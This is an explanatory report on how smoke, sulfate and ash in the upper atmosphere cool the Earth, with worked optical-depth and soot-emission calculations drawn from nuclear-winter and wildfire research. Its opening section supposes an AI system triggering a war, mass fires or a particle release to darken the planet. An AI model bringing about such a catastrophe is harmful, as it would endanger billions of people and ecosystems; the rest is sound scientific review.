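# Smoke, ash and volcanic-scale cooling as results of an AI-driven catastrophe: the mechanisms and the physical scale required

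## How particles in the upper air cool the ground

Fine particles high in the atmosphere cool the ground by blocking some sunlight. Large volcanic eruptions have caused this kind of cooling many times, and in the 1980s American and Soviet scientists argued that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could cause it on a much larger scale, which is called nuclear winter. Strictly, the term means cooling so severe that summer temperatures fall to winter levels, but Vilhelmsson and Baum (2023), in *Public health and nuclear winter*, also include milder cooling, loss of rainfall and damage to the ozone layer. Researchers who study global catastrophic risk use a wider term, abrupt sunlight reduction scenario, for any sudden loss of sunlight, whether from war, an eruption or an asteroid impact.

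Could an AI system darken and cool the planet enough to damage the living world by causing a war, mass fires or a release of particles? Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, discussed a related study in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a 2025 opinion article in Scientific American. His team asked only whether AI could kill everyone, and judged that even launching all 12,000-plus nuclear warheads would most likely not do so. But a cooling that some people survive can still badly damage forests, fisheries and crops, and Vilhelmsson and Baum think that nuclear winter may put billions of lives at risk.

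How high a column of smoke rises and how long it lasts depend on what burned, how fiercely, where and in what weather, not on who or what started the fire. Research on nuclear war, wildfires and volcanoes therefore applies unchanged to a catastrophe that an AI system sets off. AI could, however, change the likelihood and size of the triggering event.

### Two layers of air

The troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, holds nearly all of the weather. It extends to about 7 or 8 km over the poles and 16 to 18 km over the Equator, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). A smoke column 12 km tall would therefore rise above the troposphere near the poles but stop well below its top in the tropics. Air in the troposphere gets colder with height. When the Sun or a fire warms air near the ground, that air becomes lighter than the air above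 it and rises. Its water vapor then condenses and releases more heat, which makes the air rise further.

The stratosphere lies above the troposphere and extends to about 50 km. Ozone there absorbs sunlight, so the air gets warmer with height. Air that is pushed upward soon becomes colder and denser than its surroundings and sinks back, so very little air mixes up or down.

Rain removes particles from the lower layer, the troposphere. Cloud droplets form on particles and carry them down as rain, and the falling drops collect more. The National Academies estimate that water-absorbing particles stay in the troposphere for about a week, with a range from days to a few weeks. Fresh soot repels water, so rain removes it less easily at first, but it soon picks up a coating of organic matter and sulfate. In wildfire measurements that their review cites, soot became able to take up water on a timescale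 of 29 hours. Nobody has measured how well rain removes the soot of a nuclear war.

The stratosphere is too dry for rain, so particles leave it by sinking under their own weight or in a slow circulation of air that rises in the tropics, drifts toward the poles and comes down again over roughly three years. Once they reach the troposphere, rain washes them out.

The usual measure of all this is the residence time, the time in which the particles aloft fall to about 37 percent of their starting mass. If $m_0$ is the starting mass and $\tau$ the residence time, the mass left after a time $t$ is

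$m(t) = m_0\,e^{-t/\tau}$

If particles stay aloft for an average of one week in the troposphere and two years in the stratosphere, then after four weeks about 2 percent of a ton is left in the troposphere, compared with 96 percent in the stratosphere. The two-year figure is the National Academies' estimate for material from tropical eruptions. At these rates, a ton of particles in the stratosphere shades the ground for about a hundred times as long as a ton in the troposphere.

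Two years is a round figure for the residence time, and some models give different values. *Climate change modulates the stratospheric volcanic sulfate aerosol lifecycle and radiative forcing* simulated a large tropical eruption under historical climate conditions and put the sulfur's residence time at about 16 months. After three years, 22 percent of the material would remain aloft with a two-year residence time, but only 10 percent with a 16-month one.

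Latitude also affects how long particles stay in the stratosphere. In August 2017, thunderstorms created by wildfires in the Pacific Northwest of North America carried smoke into the stratosphere. *Wildfire-driven thunderstorms cause a volcano-like stratospheric injection of smoke* reports that the smoke reached Europe by August 19 and had circled the Northern Hemisphere by August 31. A satellite instrument could still distinguish it from the background in mid-December, about four months after the fires. Smoke near the ground never lasts nearly that long. Sulfate from a tropical eruption lasts much longer than this smoke did, partly because stratospheric air at high latitudes is already sinking.

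Particles also spread more widely in the stratosphere. Sulfate in the troposphere mostly stays within the hemisphere where it started, but in the stratosphere it stays aloft for years, long enough to reach both hemispheres, as *Drivers of solar radiation variability in the McMurdo Dry Valleys, Antarctica* explains.

### Soot, organic smoke, sulfate and ash

An aerosol is a suspension of fine solid or liquid particles in air. Atmospheric scientists measure its mass in teragrams (Tg), each equal to a million metric tons. Four kinds of aerosol matter for cooling, and they behave quite differently.

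Soot forms when fuel burns incompletely. Its strongly light-absorbing part, black carbon, turns sunlight into heat and warms the surrounding air, which rises and carries the soot with it. This process, called self-lofting, can lift dark smoke well above the height it would reach from the fire's heat alone.

Organic carbon, the paler part of smoke, dominates when vegetation burns. It consists of alcohols, acids and similar compounds, and mostly scatters light. Real smoke contains both organic and black carbon. According to the National Academies, models best reproduced the rise of Australian wildfire smoke in 2020 with only 2 to 2.5 percent black carbon, so a small dark fraction is enough to lift the rest. Some simulations of nuclear war have instead assumed pure black carbon, which rises faster and higher and therefore stays up longer. The National Academies consider the true mixture from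 a burning city unknown, although it greatly affects the results.

An explosive eruption throws sulfur dioxide gas into the stratosphere, where over some weeks it turns into droplets of sulfuric acid, known as sulfate aerosol (the timescale was 40 days in the simulated eruption above). These droplets cause most of the cooling after eruptions. They scatter some sunlight back to space but absorb little, so sunlight does not heat and lift them as it does soot. Some researchers have proposed releasing sulfate deliberately to counter global warming, and such a release would also resemble an eruption much more than smoke from a burning city.

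Volcanic ash is crushed rock and glass, and most of it drops out within days or weeks because its grains are large. For a small sphere in still air, the fall speed is roughly

$v = \dfrac{D^2 \rho g}{18 \mu}$

where $D$ is the diameter, $\rho$ the density of the particle, $g$ the acceleration of gravity and $\mu$ the viscosity of the air. Ten times the diameter means about a hundred times the speed. In figures that the National Academies reproduce for calm air at sea-level pressure, a particle 100 micrometers wide falls 21.6 km in a day, one of 10 micrometers falls 268 m, and one of a single micrometer falls 3 m. Soot and sulfate particles are mostly smaller still. They fall somewhat faster in the thin air of the stratosphere than these numbers suggest, but the contrast with coarse ash remains enormous. It has exceptions, though: Zhu, Toon and colleagues (2020), in *Persisting volcanic ash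 particles impact stratospheric SO2 lifetime and aerosol optical properties*, found that some ash does linger in the stratosphere, where it affects both the sulfur dioxide and the way the cloud interacts with light.

The ground cools when it gains less energy than it gives off. Soot in the stratosphere causes this by absorbing sunlight on its way down. The soot heats the air around it, but air at that height hardly mixes with the air below, so most of the heat radiates away instead of reaching the surface. Soot a kilometer above a field also shades the ground, but it warms air that can mix down to the surface within hours, so much of the lost warmth comes back. Height therefore affects how strong the cooling is as well as how long it lasts. Particles in the stratosphere also trap some of the heat that the Earth sends out, but those under a micrometer wide block much less of this long-wave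 radiation than of sunlight, so the net effect is cooling.

### From trigger to damage

Eight steps lead from a cause on the ground to harm in the living world:

1. A trigger, such as a war, mass ignition, an eruption or a deliberate release.
2. The fire or eruption that follows, and how much material it consumes or throws out.
3. The particles that result, with their mass, size and darkness.
4. The share of them that rises above the reach of rain.
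5. Their spread around the globe and the time they stay up.
6. The dimming of sunlight at the surface. Its usual measure is optical depth, a number for how strongly a layer weakens a direct beam.
7. The cooling, and with it a loss of rainfall.
8. The damage to plants, animals and food.

The later steps happen at very different speeds. Sunlight drops at once, and land cools soon after. Rainfall patterns change within 10 to 14 days, according to the National Academies. The oceans respond slowly and may stay disturbed for decades after the smoke has gone. In the worst cases, the light available for photosynthesis in the sea falls by up to half.

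Each step adds uncertainty. According to the review, the uncertainty is especially large near the start, in what burns and what the fire emits, and at the end, where the outcome depends on human behavior. The physics of radiation and climate in between is better understood. Vilhelmsson and Baum similarly call the severity of nuclear winter deeply uncertain, because nobody knows how large the war would be or how people would respond.

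Steps two to four multiply, and an invented example shows what follows from that. Suppose that 1,000 Tg of burnable material lies in the path of a set of fires. Half of it burns, 1 percent of what burns becomes soot, and 20 percent of the soot reaches the stratosphere:

1,000 Tg × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 1 Tg

If the fires are too weak to send more than 2 percent of their soot into the upper air, the amount that gets there drops to 0.1 Tg. Even if all the available material burned, that amount would rise only to 0.2 Tg. With the soot yield fixed, reaching 1 Tg would require burning several times as much material. A shortfall at one step therefore limits the final amount, and only a larger triggering event or a different kind of fire could make up for it.

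If four such factors are each uncertain by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, their product is typically uncertain by a factor of about four.

The National Academies estimated what share of the smoke from the Australian fires of 2019–20 reached the stratosphere, starting from 175 Tg of burned carbon. Dry plant matter is about half carbon, so the fires burned about 350 Tg of vegetation. At an emission factor of 18.5 grams of fine particles per kilogram of vegetation burned, they produced about 6.5 Tg of smoke. The review's own figure is 7.5 ± 5 Tg because its calculation drew inputs at random from wide ranges and discarded negative values, which raises the average. Three satellite-based estimates of the smoke that reached the stratosphere range from 0.4 to 2.1 Tg and average 1.1 Tg, which is 15 percent of 7.5 Tg. The review's mean is higher, at 28 ± 27 percent, because it averages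 the ratios from many random draws, and a few draws with very low emissions produce very high ratios. Even for fires that satellites observed throughout, the share of smoke that reached the stratosphere is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

The record Australian fire season put about 1 Tg of smoke into the stratosphere, of which only a few hundredths of a teragram was black carbon. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo raised the mass of stratospheric aerosol at least tenfold. Published models of nuclear war assume between about 5 and 150 Tg of soot, so even the smallest of these wars involves more than a hundred times as much black carbon as the Australian fires put into the stratosphere. The asteroid impact of 66 million years ago was larger still. Vermeer's team judged in Scientific American that even the world's entire nuclear stockpile could not produce as much ash.

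## How much material it takes to block sunlight

How much a layer of particles dims the Sun depends on the mass aloft, the area it covers and the amount of light that each gram intercepts. Take 5 Tg of soot, the low end of what published models of nuclear war assume, and suppose that it spreads evenly over the whole Earth. The Earth's surface measures 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square meters, and 5 Tg is 5 × 10¹² grams, so the mass above each square meter is

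$\dfrac{5 \times 10^{12}\ \text{g}}{5.1 \times 10^{14}\ \text{m}^2} \approx 0.0098\ \text{g/m}^2$

This is the column load. It comes to about 10 milligrams, roughly half the weight of a grain of rice.

The next number is the mass extinction coefficient, the area of a light beam that one gram of the particles intercepts. Extinction means absorption and scattering together, since both take light out of the direct beam. The column load times the coefficient gives the optical depth, $\tau$, which sets how much of the beam gets through:

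$\tau = k\,\dfrac{M}{A}, \qquad I = I_0\,e^{-\tau}$

Here $k$ is the coefficient, $M$ is the mass aloft, $A$ is the area, and $I_0$ and $I$ are the strength of the beam above and below the layer. The formula is exponential because each thin slice of the layer removes the same fraction of the light that reaches it. Ten slices that each remove 10 percent leave about 35 percent of the beam, rather than nothing.

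### What a gram of soot intercepts

*Light Absorption by Carbonaceous Particles* (Bond and Bergstrom, 2006) reviewed decades of measurements and put the absorption cross-section of uncoated soot at 7.5 ± 1.2 square meters per gram in green light. Earlier compilations had given a wide range of values, but the review concluded that soot varies less than most researchers believed. At 7.5 square meters per gram, 5 Tg of soot spread evenly over the globe has an optical depth of about 0.07 and absorbs 7 percent of the light from an overhead beam. Halving the beam takes an optical depth of 0.69, or about 47 Tg, and a 90 percent cut takes 2.3, or about 157 Tg. Given the stated uncertainty, the mass needed to halve the beam is between 41 and 56 Tg.

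The 7.5 figure covers only absorption. Soot also scatters light, so the direct beam weakens faster than that figure implies. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock, Oman and colleagues, 2007) simulated 5 Tg of soot with an extinction coefficient of 9 square meters per gram, of which absorption made up 6.21. *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) simulated 150 Tg and got 9.6 to 9.8, of which absorption made up 5.48. At 9.7 square meters per gram, about 36 Tg halves the direct beam and about 121 Tg removes 90 percent of it.

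Soot in both simulations absorbs less light than the measured 7.5 square meters per gram. A finding by Bond and Bergstrom may explain why. When they used realistic optical constants for soot, the common theories gave about 30 percent less absorption than instruments measured. Coupe and colleagues' value of 5.48 comes from a calculation of this general kind and is 27 percent below 7.5.

The coating that soot picks up in smoke bends extra light into the dark core, like a lens. In August 2019 a research aircraft crossed the cloud of a fire-made thunderstorm in Washington state seven times, measuring the soot and coating in single particles. Beeler, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Light absorption enhancement of black carbon in a pyrocumulonimbus cloud*, fed those measurements into an optical model. Absorption leveled off at twice that of bare soot once the coating weighed about 12 times as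 much as the core. The coating averaged 18 times the core's weight in the storm cloud, but only 1.8 times in soot from ordinary urban sources. If a burning city produced soot as thickly coated as the wildfire's, about 24 Tg of black carbon would absorb half of a beam of sunlight from directly overhead. The aircraft did not measure absorption in the storm cloud, but the model reproduced measured values for other wildfire and urban soot.

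The paler organic part of smoke also dims sunlight, but estimates of how much differ widely. The National Academies compare two modeling groups that each added 15 Tg of organic matter to 5 Tg of black carbon. The first-year loss of sunlight at the surface grew by about 20 percent in one model and about 75 percent in the other. Per teragram, the organic matter therefore dimmed the surface between about a fifteenth and a quarter as much as the black carbon, although it also changes how the particles clump, rise and settle.

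According to the review, the equations for light passing through air are highly accurate, so the errors come from the inputs. The main unknowns are the mass of particles above each square meter of ground at a given time, how much light each gram intercepts, and the share of that light the particles scatter rather than absorb.

### Low Sun, uneven smoke and scattered light

The figures so far are for a Sun directly overhead. When the Sun is lower, its light passes through more soot because its path through the layer is longer by a factor of one over the sine of the Sun's height. At 30 degrees above the horizon, the path is twice as long. Through absorption alone, 5 Tg then removes 14 percent of the direct beam instead of 7, and 50 Tg removes 77 percent instead of 52. Averaged over the sunlit half of the Earth, with each place weighted by the sunlight it normally gets, an even layer of 5 Tg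 absorbs about 13 percent of the direct light.

Smoke blocks the largest share of sunlight at high latitudes, where the Sun stays low in the sky. In the 150 Tg simulation, parts of the polar regions received less than 5 percent of their normal sunlight in the first summer.

Smoke does not start out evenly spread either. If 50 Tg stayed entirely in the Northern Hemisphere, the column load there would be double that of an even global layer, and an overhead beam would lose 77 percent of its light. The south would lose nothing, so the global average loss would be about 39 percent, compared with 52 percent for an even layer. Patchy smoke blocks less light from the planet as a whole because some of it shades places that are already dark, but it blocks much more from the places beneath it. With only 5 Tg, confining the smoke to one hemisphere hardly changes the global average, because a layer that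 thin blocks light almost in proportion to its mass.

The National Academies expect that after a war at northern mid-latitudes, most of the first year's loss of sunlight would occur in the Northern Hemisphere. After two to three years, the loss would be nearly equal in the two hemispheres, and the smoke layer would be thinnest near the Equator and thickest between 50 and 70 degrees of latitude.

The factor $e^{-\tau}$ describes only the direct beam, but scattered light also reaches the ground. A rain cloud with an optical depth of 10 lets through less than one part in 20,000 of the direct beam, which hides the Sun's disk, but the day stays bright because much of the scattered light still comes down. Less scattered light comes down through soot because soot absorbs most of the light it intercepts. In the simulation by Robock and colleagues, it scattered only 31 percent and absorbed the rest.

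### Why sulfate and ash need more mass

For round particles, the area that a gram intercepts follows from geometry:

$k = \dfrac{3Q}{4 \rho r}$

where $r$ is the radius, $\rho$ the density, and $Q$ the ratio of the light a particle intercepts to the light that falls on its cross-section. With the radius in micrometers and the density in grams per cubic centimeter, $k$ comes out in square meters per gram. $Q$ is about 2 for grains much larger than the wavelength of light, and can reach 3 or more for particles close to it in size.

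A droplet of volcanic sulfate typically has a radius of about half a micrometer and a density of about 1.7 grams per cubic centimeter. With $Q$ at 3, its coefficient is about 2.6 square meters per gram, just over a quarter of soot's. Halving the direct beam would take about 136 Tg of droplets, and a 90 percent cut about 450 Tg. These are rough figures for one assumed size. Larger eruptions would need more sulfate for the same dimming because they tend to produce larger droplets.

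Sulfate reduces sunlight at the ground much less than it dims the direct beam, because most of the light it removes from the beam still reaches the ground from the bright sky around the Sun. Coupe and colleagues put the cloud from Pinatubo at 35 Tg of sulfate aerosol. Spread evenly, it would have an optical depth of about 0.18 and remove 16 percent of an overhead beam. But according to Robock and colleagues, the loss of sunlight at the surface peaked at a global average of only 4 watts per square meter, or about 2.5 percent of the normal 160.

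This happens because a droplet about as wide as the wavelength sends most of the light onward. Waves scattered by its different parts reinforce one another in the forward direction and largely cancel in others. For a thin layer, the share of light that fails to reach the ground is roughly

$\tau\,[(1-\omega) + \omega\beta]$

where $\omega$ is the share of intercepted light that the particles scatter and $\beta$ is the share of scattered light that goes back up. Sulfate scatters practically everything it intercepts. If a fifth of that goes back up, the ground loses 0.2 of the optical depth. For soot that scatters 31 percent, with the same fifth going back up, the ground loses about 0.75 of it, nearly four times as much.

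The simulated difference is larger still. The 5 Tg of soot reduced sunlight at the surface by up to 15 watts per square meter, or 3 per teragram, while Pinatubo's sulfate reduced it by about 0.11 per teragram. Soot was therefore about 26 times as effective by mass. Its larger extinction coefficient accounts for a factor of about 3.5, and the remaining factor of seven or eight arises mostly because soot absorbs light that sulfate would scatter forward. This remaining factor is about twice the thin-layer estimate, which ignores ordinary clouds and depends on the assumed droplet size. The ground also cools less under sulfate for a given optical depth, because the forward-scattered light still warms it, whereas most of the energy absorbed by soot in the stratosphere stays high in the atmosphere.

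Coarse ash blocks far less sunlight per gram than sulfate. In a grain 100 micrometers wide, with a density of 2.5, nearly all of the mass is in the interior, where it blocks no additional light, so the coefficient is only 0.012 square meters per gram. Halving the direct beam with such grains would take about 29,000 Tg, some 800 times as much as with soot. The grains fall more than 20 km in a day, so an eruption would have to replace nearly all of them daily to keep the sky dark. Grains 10 micrometers wide would require a tenth of the mass, about 2,900 Tg, but at this density they would fall from a height of 20 km in about four weeks. Robock and colleagues note that ash absorbs much less light than smoke from nuclear fires, so sunlight does little to lift it.

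### Why twice the soot does less than twice the dimming

When the soot layer is thin, the light it absorbs grows almost in proportion to its mass. Doubling the soot from 5 to 10 Tg raises the share absorbed from an overhead beam from 7 to 14 percent. Doubling it from 50 to 100 Tg raises the share from 52 to 77 percent, and doubling it from 150 to 300 Tg raises it only from 89 to 99 percent, because little light remains for the added soot to absorb.

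Climate models behave the same way. The National Academies compiled simulations of the second year after a war, when the soot has spread across both hemispheres. For injections of up to about 5 Tg, each teragram aloft reduced sunlight at the surface by about 2.7 watts per square meter. Above that, each additional teragram blocks less. On the review's fitted curve, 10 Tg removes about 29 watts per square meter and 20 Tg about 51.

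The fraction of sunlight that gets through matters more to life that depends on light than the fraction lost. Doubling the mass of material squares the fraction that gets through. At 150 Tg, about 11 percent of an overhead beam escapes absorption, and at 300 Tg only 1.2 percent does. This doubling increases the energy lost from the beam by about a tenth, but it cuts the direct light reaching a leaf below to about one-ninth.

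Adding soot also changes the size of the particles. Soot forms as beads that stick together in open chains, and when two chains collide they join. Twice as many particles in the same air collide about four times as often, so a large injection clumps faster than a small one. Coupe and colleagues simulated this growth, starting from beads of 0.03 micrometers. The effective radius of the clumps, an average weighted by their area, began at about 0.11 micrometers, passed 1 micrometer within two years and peaked above 1.3.

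Clumping at first made the soot slightly better at blocking light. Extinction, the sum of absorption and scattering, rose from about 7 square meters per gram for particles of 0.1 micrometers to a peak near 10 for those between 0.3 and 0.56 micrometers. Most of the soot was in that size range during the first few months. Extinction fell somewhat as the clumps grew past it. Absorption stayed at 5.48 square meters per gram nearly throughout, so the changes came from scattering. Soot in open chains can keep its absorption because light still reaches the beads inside. Bond and Bergstrom likewise describe fresh soot as clusters that absorb light in much the same way as particles smaller than the wavelength.

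After about two years the clumps had become heavy enough to fall out quickly. Their residence time was 3.5 years, compared with 4.6 years in an older model that kept every particle at 0.1 micrometers. Ten years after the injection, less than 2 Tg remained aloft, compared with 19 Tg in the older model. Clumping shortened the darkness considerably but did little to lessen it in the worst years.

### From wildfire smoke to an asteroid impact

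The table applies the formula to five masses of soot, first with the measured absorption of 7.5 square meters per gram and then with the total extinction (absorption plus scattering) of 9.7 square meters per gram. All the figures are calculated assuming an even layer of soot around the globe, an overhead Sun and green light.

| Soot aloft (Tg) | Column load (g/m²) | Optical depth, absorption only | Direct light lost to absorption | Optical depth, full extinction | Direct light lost in total |
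|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0006 | 0.004 | 0.4% | 0.006 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 0.0098 | 0.07 | 7% | 0.10 | 9% |
| 50 | 0.098 | 0.74 | 52% | 0.95 | 61% |
| 150 | 0.29 | 2.2 | 89% | 2.9 | 94% |
| 15,000 | 29 | 221 | practically 100% | 285 | practically 100% |

The smallest mass is similar only in total weight to the smoke that the August 2017 fires in British Columbia sent into the stratosphere. Coupe and colleagues describe a few tenths of a teragram of smoke, of which a few percent was black carbon, or roughly 0.01 Tg of soot. Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, mistakenly reported all of the smoke as black carbon.

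*How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the 5 Tg case represents a war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The 50 and 150 Tg cases began as simple test scenarios for a large war, and Robock, Xia and colleagues consider 150 Tg still possible with the present American and Russian arsenals. Simulations of the asteroid impact 66 million years ago have used tens of thousands of teragrams. Even if 99 percent of the 15,000 Tg in the last row fell out of the atmosphere immediately, the rest would match the 150 Tg case.

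For 150 Tg, the formula gives a larger loss of sunlight than the climate models do. The table lists 89 percent for absorption and 94 percent for the direct beam. In both models that Coupe and colleagues compared, sunlight at the surface fell by 60 to 70 percent during the first six months. Joshua Coupe, the lead researcher, told Eos the loss was around 75 percent for the first couple of years.

Part of the difference comes from the coefficient. With the simulation's own absorption of 5.48 square meters per gram, the formula gives 80 percent. Some soot also falls out within months, and the rest is unevenly spread at first. About half of the Sun's energy arrives as near-infrared light, which soot intercepts less strongly than green light. A low Sun, by contrast, increases the loss. For 5 Tg these errors happen to nearly cancel. The simulated maximum loss of 15 watts per square meter is about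 9 percent of normal sunlight, and the formula gives 7 to 9 percent.

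## How much soot burning cities would make

In models of nuclear war, the 5 to 150 Tg of soot comes mostly from burning cities. Researchers estimate such amounts by multiplying four numbers. Wolfgang Seiler and Paul Crutzen used the formula for burning vegetation in 1980, and the National Academies apply it to nuclear fires:

$E = A \times F \times C \times S$

$E$ is the mass of soot and $A$ is the burned area. $F$ is the fuel load, the mass of burnable material per square meter of ground. $C$ is the fraction of that fuel that burns, and $S$ is the soot emission factor, the grams of soot emitted per kilogram of fuel burned.

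Buildings hold much more fuel per square meter than the districts around them. In a 1991 survey of American cities by Bush and colleagues, residential buildings held 134 kg of fuel per square meter but covered less than a tenth of the ground, so residential districts averaged only 13 kg. Commercial districts averaged 24 kg, industrial districts 44 kg, and whole cities 14 to 21 kg. Dense centers hold much more. In 1982, Larson and Small estimated 234 to 625 kg per square meter for the cores of three hypothetical American cities.

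Published studies assume that between 19 and 100 percent of the fuel burns, and the National Academies found little data from real urban fires to choose among these values.

The emission factor depends on the fuel. Burning buildings emit about 7.7 grams of soot per kilogram, according to a 2023 compilation that the review cites. Burning garbage emits about 1.4, though only three studies measured it, and oil burning on the sea after the Deepwater Horizon spill emitted 39 to 53. *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts* (Toon, Turco and colleagues, 2007) estimates a value for a whole city from its materials. It assigns 10 grams per kilogram to wood, 60 to petroleum products, 80 to plastics and 100 to asphalt roofing. Wood made up 83 percent of the fuel but only about 40 percent of the soot. The average was about 20 grams, or 16 after subtracting a fifth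 for soot that rain washes out of the fire's own cloud.

The table covers one city fire of 13 km², the burned area that Toon and colleagues use for Hiroshima. The low fuel load is the bottom of the American citywide range, the middle one is close to an estimate for Hiroshima, and the high one comes from a district of Hamburg.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burned area (km²) | 13 | 13 | 13 |
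| Fuel load (kg/m²) | 14 | 40 | 160 |
| Fraction burned | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Soot per kg of fuel burned (g) | 1.4 | 7.7 | 20 |
| Soot (metric tons) | 130 | 3,000 | 42,000 |

The high result is more than 300 times the low one, although no single factor varies by more than about 14 times. A real fire would probably not be at the extreme on every factor. Producing 5 Tg of soot would take about 120 fires that match the high result, or about 1,700 that match the middle one. These counts don't account for how much of the soot rises above the rain.

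### From flash to firestorm

A nuclear explosion in the lower atmosphere releases about 35 percent of its energy as heat radiation, which can ignite material kilometers away. Thin fuels such as paper and fabric catch first. The shock wave carries about half of the energy and mostly arrives after the heat. It can blow out flames, but it also leaves smoldering debris, breaks gas lines and damages electrical equipment. The National Academies cite an estimate that the blast started more than half of the fires in Hiroshima in these ways, but they consider the relative importance of heat and blast unknown.

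Buildings also block some of the heat that would start fires. In 2007, Marrs and colleagues simulated a 10-kiloton explosion in San Francisco (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT). They found that the city's buildings and terrain shielded much of the ground that would be hot enough to ignite if the terrain were flat and empty. The National Academies therefore suspect that climate studies overestimate the burned area.

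Separate fires may merge into a firestorm, a mass fire whose rising column of air draws in wind from all sides. The inward wind keeps the fire from spreading, but nearly everything inside it burns. A conflagration, by contrast, has a front that moves with the wind. In 1965 Rodden and colleagues derived four conditions for a firestorm from the fires of the Second World War:

- at least 39 kg of fuel per square meter
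- at least half of the structures burning at the same time
- a surface wind below 3.6 meters per second
- a fire area larger than 1.3 km²

The fuel threshold is an estimate for Hiroshima, so it rests on very little evidence. If it is roughly right, an average American city, with 14 to 21 kg of fuel per square meter, has too little for a firestorm outside its denser districts. The National Academies committee knew of no climate study that had applied these conditions. Most assume that every explosion starts a mass fire, which the committee considers unlikely.

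The Hiroshima bomb exploded at about 8:15 a.m. Fires were widespread half an hour later, and the violent phase lasted from about 11 a.m. to 3 p.m. In 1943, incendiary bombs set off a firestorm of similar size in Hamburg, which covered about 10 km² and burned for five to six hours. The Nagasaki bomb was roughly as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but it burned only a quarter of the area and completely destroyed and burned 23 percent of the buildings, compared with 63 percent in Hiroshima. The usual explanations are terrain, building density and weather.

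Toon and colleagues scale their burned areas from Hiroshima alone. Using the average of Hiroshima and Nagasaki instead would cut the burned area, and therefore the soot, by more than a third.

The amount of fuel is uncertain even for these well-studied fires. Estimates for parts of Hamburg range from 120 to 470 kg per square meter. For Hiroshima, Toon and colleagues assumed 160 kg per square meter, four times the figure from Rodden and colleagues. They calculated that the fires released more than 1,000 times as much heat as the explosion. With the lower fuel load, the fires would still have released about 300 times as much.

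### Old cities and new ones

Several differences suggest that the wartime fires overstate how much soot a modern city would emit. Since 1945, builders have changed their materials and adopted standards for fire-resistant construction, and home furnishings have changed too. Coal was a large additional fuel in wartime Dresden. Where concrete predominates, collapsed walls could bury material that would otherwise burn.

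Some changes would instead increase the soot. Cities now hold far more people and goods. Plastics use per person in the United States doubled between 1980 and 1995, and Toon and colleagues calculated that doubling the plastic in their fuel mix would raise the soot from 16 to 18 grams per kilogram of fuel. A building without a wooden frame can also contain plenty of fuel. A survey of Indian offices found 19 kg of fuel per square meter of floor, nearly all of it wood and paper, an amount similar to that in British offices. Ten such floors would hold 190 kg per square meter of ground under the building, although streets and open spaces lower the average for the district.

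Firefighting could in principle limit how far the fires spread, but in Hiroshima and Nagasaki the bombs destroyed most of the equipment, and surviving crews could not get near the fires. Nobody knows how well a modern fire service would do.

### Estimating fuel from population

The first nuclear winter paper, by Turco and colleagues in 1983, assumed that a war between the superpowers would burn 4,950 Tg of urban fuel and release about 46 Tg of black carbon. That is about 9 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, close to the modern figure for buildings.

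Most of the world's cities had no survey of burnable material, so Toon, Robock and their colleagues estimated it from population. The developed world had about 11,400 Tg of fuel and 1.1 billion people in 1980, or roughly 11 metric tons per person. American surveys of buildings supported this figure, giving between 9 and 17 tons per person. At 11 tons per person, a district with 10,000 people per square kilometer has 110 kg of fuel per square meter.

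The 2007 paper used vehicles, solid waste and other indirect measures to conclude that city dwellers in developing countries may have about half as much fuel per person. Toon, Robock and Turco (2008), in *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, set that ratio to 1 and added 8 kg of fuel per square meter regardless of population. They assumed that all the fuel in the burned area burns. For the India–Pakistan war behind the 5 Tg case, with each side using 50 weapons of 15 kilotons, they calculated 6.6 Tg of soot. *Climate and chemistry effects of a regional scale nuclear conflict*, which used a different family of climate models, tested amounts from 1 to 12 Tg for the same war because the fuel load and the targeting were so uncertain.

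The 2008 article also considered a war among the major powers with 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons, each burning 86.6 km². Such a war would produce 180 Tg of soot, somewhat more than the 150 Tg in the standard simulation of a large war.

In the India–Pakistan war, each weapon produces 0.066 Tg of soot from 13 km², which implies about 320 kg of fuel per square meter, eight times the 1965 estimate for Hiroshima and twice the high value in the table above. That much fuel corresponds to about 27,500 people per square kilometer, a density that is realistic only for the crowded centers of very large cities. If people in India and Pakistan own half as much burnable material as people in rich countries, the war's soot total falls to 3.3 Tg.

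In the 4,400-weapon war, the average fuel load is only about 30 kg per square meter, because larger weapons also burn suburbs and the later targets are smaller towns. The thousandth target in the United States has a population density of 550 people per square kilometer and a fuel load of 14 kg per square meter. The average for the whole war is below the firestorm threshold from 1965, yet everything still burns in the calculation.

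In 2019 Toon and colleagues modeled another war between India and Pakistan, with 250 weapons and a total yield of up to 25 megatons, compared with 1.5 megatons in the earlier war. They again assumed that each kilogram of fuel burned would produce 20 grams of soot, but that only half of the fuel in the initial fire zone would burn where a conflagration formed instead of a firestorm.

### Why the totals may be too high

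The easiest objection to the 2008 calculation is that it chose targets in order of population, which maximized the fuel under each weapon. The National Academies instead assume that most weapons would be aimed at military sites, and that most of these lie outside cities. Toon and colleagues had already argued that the distinction matters less in a large war, because military, economic and political targets are usually in urban areas. Their example was a late-1980s study in which Bush, Small and colleagues modeled a Soviet attack on 3,030 specific targets in the United States, such as bases, refineries and harbors. No weapon was aimed at a city as such, but the modeled attack destroyed half of the country's urban area.

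In that same study, the 3,030 targets occupied only 348 separate sites, so most of the weapons struck ground that was already burning. The attack produced 37 Tg of smoke, which Toon and colleagues consider equivalent to about 21 Tg of soot. They modeled their own attack on the United States with a third as many weapons and hardly any overlap, and it produced 28 Tg of soot, about four times as much per weapon. The number of warheads is therefore a poor guide to soot when targets overlap, although the overlap here did little to reduce the total.

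The figure of 4,400 weapons is also hard to defend as a forecast. It is the most that a 2002 treaty would have let the United States and Russia deploy, and all of them explode in the calculation. The National Academies consider it more likely that about half of an arsenal would explode, since some weapons would be in reserve or under maintenance, and others would fail. Toon and colleagues acknowledged that the number was high but argued that the weapons' real average yield, which exceeds 100 kilotons, would make up for it. Halving the number would also remove much less than half of the soot. In their simulated attacks with 2,000 weapons, the first 510 to 661, depending on the country, produced half of the soot.

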